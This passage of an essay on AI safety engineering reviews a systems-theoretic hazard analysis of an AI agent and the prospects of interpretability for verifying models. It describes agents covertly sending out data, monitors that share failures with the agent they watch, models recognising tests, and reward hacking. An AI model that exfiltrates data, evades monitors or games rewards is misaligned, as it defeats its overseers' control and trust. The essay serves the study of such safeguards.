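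Mylius drew the system boundary around the company and left the internet outside. He listed six losses, from stolen intellectual property to legal violations, and followed the first through the analysis. He printed four of the 18 hazards and followed one, that the agent transmits sensitive data to external entities. The control structure includes the agent, its users, the team that maintains the safeguards, two models that check the agent's work (a weaker model and a second copy of the agent), a human auditor, a periodic evaluator, and the software that passes work between them. He then examined the commands between these parts and traced four unsafe ones to possible causes.

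The causes are mostly organisational or mundane. People may delay a shutdown because they are under pressure to finish a project and the security staff lack the authority to insist. A bug may make a reset ineffective, with no check to reveal it. An auditor may come to trust the agent too much. Information may survive where the designers did not expect it. Mylius says that addressing these causes would strengthen the earlier safety case, which was not meant to be exhaustive. The delayed shutdown seems the most valuable find, because an analyst who thinks only about what the agent might attempt has no reason to consider the authority of the security staff.

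The demonstration is less convincing on hazards than on causes. Mylius assumes that somebody has already produced the hazard list by threat modelling, so his analysis is not evidence that the list is complete. The list is also about twice as long as Leveson and Thomas recommend, and some entries overlap. One entry, in which the agent hides data in harmless-looking output, describes a way of transmitting data and is therefore a cause of the hazard he analysed. He classifies the ineffective reset as an unsafe command, but the command was correct and had no effect, so under Thomas's scheme the problem would belong in the control path. No second team analysed the same case by another method, and Mylius concedes that other systematic approaches might reach similar results. He recommends a trial inside a company, and cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months,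 found defects behind at least four major incidents.

This analysis refines only the organisation and tools around the model. The agent remains one box with arrows in and out. Mylius acknowledges this and treats processes inside the model as a separate field of research.

### Is one box enough?

STPA treats a pilot as one box too. Airlines don't analyze the parts of a pilot's brain. They rely on training, regular tests, a second pilot and warning systems. The same approach is clearly sound for some hazards around AI. If the computer that runs an agent has no outside connection, the agent can't send secret code out, whatever its reasons for trying. Evidence about a network connection is also much easier to get than evidence about a model's millions or billions of adjustable numbers.

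The approach is weaker when the hazard lies in the meaning of an answer. A biology student and a would-be poisoner may ask similar questions, and the answer leaves through the same channel as every other answer. Blocking that channel would make the product useless, so something has to judge the content. This is usually another learned component, so the analysis has moved the problem to that component. Mylius's agent has a milder version of this problem because it needs the web for its work.

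The comparison with pilots also fails on independence. Two pilots with the same training still have different brains, whereas one of the monitors in Mylius's control structure is a copy of the agent it monitors, so a request that misleads one may well mislead the other. The shared fraction *s* in the failure budget could therefore be close to 1 for some kinds of error. The control structure diagram can also omit an arrow between agents that interact. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that AI agents had interacted although their developer had meant to isolate them from one another.

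The most serious objection to treating a model as one sealed box is that everything known about it then comes from its behaviour, mostly in tests. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Pilots also behave better than usual on check flights, but examiners know roughly how people differ when watched, and nobody has comparable experience with each new model. Treating the model as one box is therefore enough, and the better choice, where engineers can enforce a boundary. But if safety depends on the model behaving in use as it did in tests, somebody has to find out what happens inside it.

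### Could interpretability supply the missing parts?

Interpretability is research into how trained networks compute their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides its most ambitious form into three steps: split the network into parts, describe what each part does, and check the descriptions. If this worked completely, engineers could trace a safety constraint to components after training, as they normally do before building a system.

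*Causal abstraction* makes the check precise. Researchers propose a simple description of the computation and match each of its variables to some part of the network's activity. They then change that part and see whether the output changes as the description predicts. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed description is that it first computes S, the sum of the first two, and then adds the third:

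1. Run the network on 2, 3 and 4. S should be 5, and the answer is 9.
2. Run it on 6, 1 and 5. S should be 7, and the answer is 12.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace the activity matched to S with the activity from the second run.

The answer should now be 7 + 4 = 11. A network that added the last two numbers first would give the right answer in the first two runs and would probably fail the third. In general, let τ translate the network's state into the variables of the description, N be the network with some internal change, and H be the description with the matching change. The requirement is that for every input x and every matched pair of changes

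τ(N(x)) = H(τ(x))

This is stricter than refinement, which compares only what the two levels do when nobody interferes.

For a safety argument, the equation would have to hold over a stated range of inputs, including the strange ones an attacker might use. A high average over ordinary text would not be enough. The description would also have to cover everything in the network that could produce the loss, because any unexplained part may contain a second way of producing the same answer. The translation τ has to be simple, too. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proved that if τ can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network matches any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. The equation may then hold only because τ performs computation that the network does not.

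The remainder was a practical problem with the sparse autoencoder, the leading method of 2024. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of features that people can read. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replaced the original activity with the rewritten version at a single layer, the model's predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The readable features had left out much of what the model used, so analysts who searched them for a dangerous ability and found nothing could not have ruled it out.

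In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata thinks that such rewriting was largely unnecessary. His working hypothesis is that a network's own neurons are mostly readable, and he argues that the field misread the early evidence against this. In the last layer of one much-studied image model, almost no neurons were easy to interpret, but ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share to between 99% and 100%. If he is right, the remainder becomes less of a problem, because the neurons are already part of the network and don't replace anything in it. Engineers would still know only what the individual neurons represent. Shone and Dunlap report that networks store a fact across many neurons, so engineers would also need to understand every combination of neurons that matters.

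Two prominent teams have stopped making complete decomposition their main aim. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explained that his group at Google DeepMind had turned to problems on which it could measure progress with current models. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gives is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to obtain. Another is urgency. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read their written reasoning may miss more, and investigators of real incidents need to know what a model was computing when it acted. A developer's safety case for the next few years should therefore not rely on a complete decomposition, although neither announcement proves that one is impossible.

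The new tools look for particular states inside the model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct the activity from those words. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the descriptions revealed cases where it took a situation for a test without saying so. Such cases bear on whether test results carry over to use. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so a description could in principle carry the information in a form that the third model can decode but a human reader misunderstands. The researchers therefore checked their cases by other methods.

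Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating at the task. Engineers can attach a safety constraint to such a signal, as they would to a sensor. Like the train detector at Norwich Road, the signal indicates the dangerous state only while the two remain connected, and retraining the model may change that connection. Lindsey says tools for translating internal activity are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

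Developers could also design some of the parts in advance. Anthropic's alignment blog describes a method from July 2026 that confines knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses to separate modules during training, so that a developer can switch a module off. Engineers could then trace the loss to a component and state a requirement for it, that the model cannot give the dangerous help when the module is off. To show that the model meets this requirement, they would have to show that the rest of the network has not learned the same facts and cannot infer them from what it did learn. A model good enough at general science might be able to infer them.
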